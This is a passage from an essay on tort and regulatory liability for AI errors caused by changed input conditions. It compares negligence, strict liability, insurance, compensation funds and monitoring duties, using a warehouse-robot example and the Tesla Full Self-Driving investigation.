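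LED flicker is well known to camera engineers, so a jury could reasonably find that the maker should have tested for it. It would be harder to argue that the maker should have tested that particular jacket, although the worker could still argue that the robot should have had a bumper. Both disputes are mainly about what the maker should have done rather than whether it could have imagined a collision.

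### Do courts need new rules?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, thinks existing English law can adapt. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects judges to extend existing principles case by case, as they have for earlier technologies. It suggests that the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to notice and harmful. That would cover many failures on images from new scanners. The developer of a general-purpose model, however, would be unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. If the robot's maker had built its detector on such a model, it would probably bear the liability unless its contract shifted some of it to the model's developer.

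Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, also defends the existing rules and treats damage from an ordinary malfunction as a foreseeable risk. For failures in which a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, she wants courts to describe the risk very generally, because companies could otherwise always say they had not expected that particular failure. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) similarly argues that if language models invent legal citations through a known mechanism, the errors are a foreseeable engineering risk and lawyers cannot present them as an unimaginable surprise. Covariate shift is also a known mechanism, and researchers have published on it for over 25 years.

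Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, warns that calling AI "unpredictable" can mislead people assessing whether liability rules are adequate. Harm comes about through particular applications, which people design and choose to use. In her view, the harder problem is that so many people contribute to the result. *Acting with AI* (2026) shares this worry, accepting that a general description of the risk can help establish a duty of care but objecting that it does not divide the blame between the parties. For example, knowing that robots may miss people in new lighting does not determine how much the maker and the warehouse owner who changed the lamps should each pay.

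Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor address the problem of several parties with a systems theory of foreseeability and fault. They look for fault across the whole chain of companies that build, supply and use an AI system, instead of concentrating on the model's error. For the robot, this would mean asking who could have noticed the change of lamps, who knew that lighting mattered and whether anyone had arranged for that information to reach the maker. People could have asked these questions before the accident without predicting what the network would do. The approach is less helpful when no one in the chain had the relevant information, as with the jacket.

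Abungu wants American courts to change how they decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Judges, not juries, make this decision, and in states such as New York they examine the particular facts, so they can dismiss a claim as unforeseeable before a jury hears it. In his example, an AI agent that schedules operations wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that nobody could have anticipated how the agent's planning would interact with the hospital's data. Abungu would have judges treat injuries from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as a foreseeable category of harm. The jury would then decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the harm was too remote.

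His main reason is that opacity results from design choices. Developers could use simpler models that people can inspect, but they prefer accuracy, so in his view they should not benefit from the unpredictability that follows. This is persuasive for some systems. Selbst describes a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues, that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, probably because these patients noticed their symptoms early and received urgent treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent treatment could have sent its asthma patients home. The researchers could see this problem because they had built the model to be interpretable.

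Transparency does not solve the problem of covariate shift, though. The straight line fitted to y = x² is as transparent as a model can be, but its training data do not show how far off it is at x = 2. The better reason to hold a developer responsible is that it chose to sell the system for conditions in which it had not measured the error. That reason applies equally to transparent and opaque models. Abungu also limits his proposal to personal injuries and to agents that carry out many steps with little or no human supervision, so it would not directly cover a simple pedestrian detector.

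*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that unusual AI errors create a "foreseeability gap" because the traditional categories of tort law, which governs compensation for such injuries, have foreseeability built into them. It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure, which would require developers to keep good records of where their data and components came from and how they used them. For example, the maker would be the natural party to pay if the robot failed because its training set had no images under LED lamps, and the customer would be if it failed because they had painted over the camera.

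The gap may be narrower for physical injuries than its name suggests, because under *Hughes* the error need not be foreseeable. It can also be hard to find out why an error occurred. At least three explanations fit the reported facts of the Tesla crashes, and two copies of a network that differ only in their random seed can respond differently to the same change. If one copy misses a worker whom the other would have detected, the immediate reason is chance. The maker's records would help more if they showed which conditions the maker had tested and how it responded to the results.

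Selbst accepts that most AI errors would count as foreseeable under existing doctrine. He is concerned about the people who use the tools. A doctor using a system that finds patterns no human can see has no good basis for deciding when to overrule it, so taking more care may not prevent errors. A court could hold the doctor liable for every mistake, which would amount to strict liability, or for none. Selbst expects courts to avoid strict liability, and many injured patients would then go without compensation.

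Selbst treats a car's vision system as an exception, because a person can see whether there is a pedestrian ahead. But a driver who sees the pedestrian may still find out too late that the software has not detected them. Selbst discusses this problem under human limits on attention. He cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

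### The case for regulation before harm

Kovač (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, doubts that liability can deal with hazards the designers did not contemplate. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Let x be what it spends on safety, p(x) the resulting chance of an accident and h the harm. Society would want the company to minimize

x + p(x) · h.

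If the company can pay only y in damages, and y is less than h, it will instead minimize x + p(x) · y. Suppose spending €x million leaves a 1/(1 + x) chance of an accident that would cost €100 million. The best amount to spend is €9 million, which leaves a 10% chance. A company that could pay only €25 million in damages would spend €4 million and leave a 20% chance. Kovač concludes that lawmakers should rely on efficient safety regulation before harm occurs.

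Regulators need foresight as well. The AI Act relies on companies to classify and assess risks in advance, but it also requires providers to update their risk assessment with evidence from use. A common criticism is that some harms become apparent only when people use a system, which is a fair objection to a list of hazards that a provider never updates, but less so to the Act as a whole. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision, would also help, but only with conditions that occur during the trial.

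A regulator can require precautions against conditions it has not identified more easily than it can predict them. For example, it could limit the robot's speed near people without foreseeing the problem with jackets. But every customer would then have a slower robot, including those whose staff never cause it to fail.

### Who would look for shifts?

The remedies differ in how strongly they encourage developers to look for dangerous shifts. In the previous section, a €5,000 test of a new lamp had a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause €1 million of harm. Suppose that the maker can fix any fault it finds at little cost, and that it expects to pay a share q of any harm that occurs. The test then saves the maker

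0.05 × q × €1,000,000 = €50,000 · q

on average. It is worth €5,000 to the maker only if q is more than 10%.

| Remedy | The maker's incentive to look | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Strong if a court would expect the test and the victim can prove its case; otherwise weak | Injured people who cannot prove fault, and sometimes users |
| Strict liability | Strong if the maker can pay | The maker, and its customers through higher prices |
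| Liability insurance | Weak if the premium is fixed; stronger if it depends on testing | Policyholders |
| Compensation fund | Weak if every company pays the same levy | All contributors, including careful ones |
| Duties to monitor and restrict use | Direct, if regulators enforce them | Makers, and users who lose the system in excluded conditions |

Negligence law can discourage developers from testing for these failures. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that the foreseeability of AI harms depends largely on how diligently developers investigate their own systems, which they now have little incentive to do. If a maker tests the robot under LED lamps, finds a 2% miss rate and sells it anyway, the result is evidence against it, whereas a maker that never ran the test can say it did not know. Courts can counter this by asking what the maker should have known, but that works best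 for conditions already well known in the industry. *Position*, by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, links technical research to explicit categories of foreseeable harm, which could make more conditions count as well known.

Courts can also change who has to prove what. Abungu notes that American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof when a defendant's own conduct made the facts hard to establish. The UK taskforce suggests that judges could draw inferences against a company that failed to keep records. Either rule would raise q for a company that avoids looking for risks.

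Strict liability makes someone pay for harm without proof that they were careless. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that it usually attaches to a source of danger rather than to anyone's conduct. If the maker must pay for every collision, it cannot use ignorance as a defence, and it has a reason to run any test that would save it more money than the test costs. Strict liability cannot motivate a test that nobody has thought of, but it can give the maker a reason to take general precautions, such as fitting the bumper. It may also lead the maker to sell fewer robots or none, which would be a loss if they are safer than the forklifts they replace.

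The EU's product liability rules are strict in this sense, but the defence about the state of scientific knowledge makes foreseeability relevant again. In Britain, the taskforce expects strict liability to apply narrowly, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The robot would be covered, but a sepsis alert that a hospital uses as a service probably would not.

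Insurance compensates victims more reliably, and Lior argues that insurers can also encourage their customers to be careful. An insurer could offer the robot's maker a lower premium in exchange for test results under ten common types of lamp. But insurance also creates moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay. Insurers also base premiums on claims that arose under past conditions, so a covariate shift can make both their estimates and the model's wrong.

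Shared software makes this worse. If 1,000 robots each have an independent 1% chance of causing a claim in a year, the insurer will face about 10 claims on average, and usually between 4 and 16. If the robots all run the same network, and there is a 1% chance each year of a change that makes every one of them cause a claim, the average is still 10, but the insurer faces either no claims or 1,000. COVID-19 was this kind of change for the sepsis alerts, because it reached many hospitals at about the same time.

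A fund can spread such losses over a whole industry. *The AI Liability Puzzle* proposes one to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, which it says can discourage useful products. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points to two existing models, an American vaccine fund financed by a tax on each dose and a common pool financed by nuclear operators. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar arrangement for robots would spare an injured worker a dispute about flickering lamps. But if every maker pays €100 per robot into the fund regardless of its record, q is zero and the lamp test is no longer worth its cost to the maker. A fund therefore works better alongside liability or safety rules than in place of them, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* presents it as a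 complement to fault-based liability.

Duties to monitor and restrict use can apply before anyone is hurt. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes a suggestion that developers probably have a duty to provide simple, inexpensive checks on a system's inputs and should tell buyers about its limits. For the robot, a check for dark bands across the image would cost little once somebody had thought of it, and a more general monitor might detect that the images had changed without identifying the lamps. Users would bear part of the burden, as in the Thai clinics, where nurses had to retake photographs that the system rejected.

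Monitoring can also increase a company's legal exposure. The UK taskforce suggests that a developer that issues updates to deal with known risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care, which seems to reward companies that leave their products alone. A&O Shearman expects the effect to be small, because a company that withholds an update risks both more accidents and a finding that it was careless. That is plausible for known faults, but the same risks are a weaker reason to look for new ones. An explicit legal duty to monitor would remove the advantage of not looking.

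For well-known conditions such as low sun, the best combination is probably a duty to test and monitor, with liability for companies that fail to do so. For conditions that nobody has identified, limits on speed or use can reduce the harm, and strict liability or a fund can compensate people who are still injured.

### The Tesla record

In the Tesla investigation, both the change of inputs and the kind of harm were foreseeable, since drivers regularly meet glare and fog, and a car that does not detect a vehicle ahead may hit it. Knowing about these conditions was not enough to predict how Full Self-Driving would respond or whether its degradation detection system would warn the driver in time, but Tesla could have tested both to some extent. The public record does not show what it measured before the first crashes. In late June 2024, Tesla reported a fatal crash to NHTSA and began work on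 an update the next day, so by then it had a specific reason to investigate this type of failure. That makes it harder to call later, similar crashes unforeseeable, but it does not show that Tesla was careless or that the system is defective, because a manufacturer can know about a risk and still have taken reasonable precautions. The most useful evidence would be the detection distances, training-data counts and warning times that NHTSA has requested, together with the dates on which Tesla obtained them. If the tests predated the crashes and showed late warnings, Tesla would have foreseen the model's response as well as the glare. If Tesla never ran such tests, the dispute would be about whether a reasonable manufacturer would have done so before selling the system.
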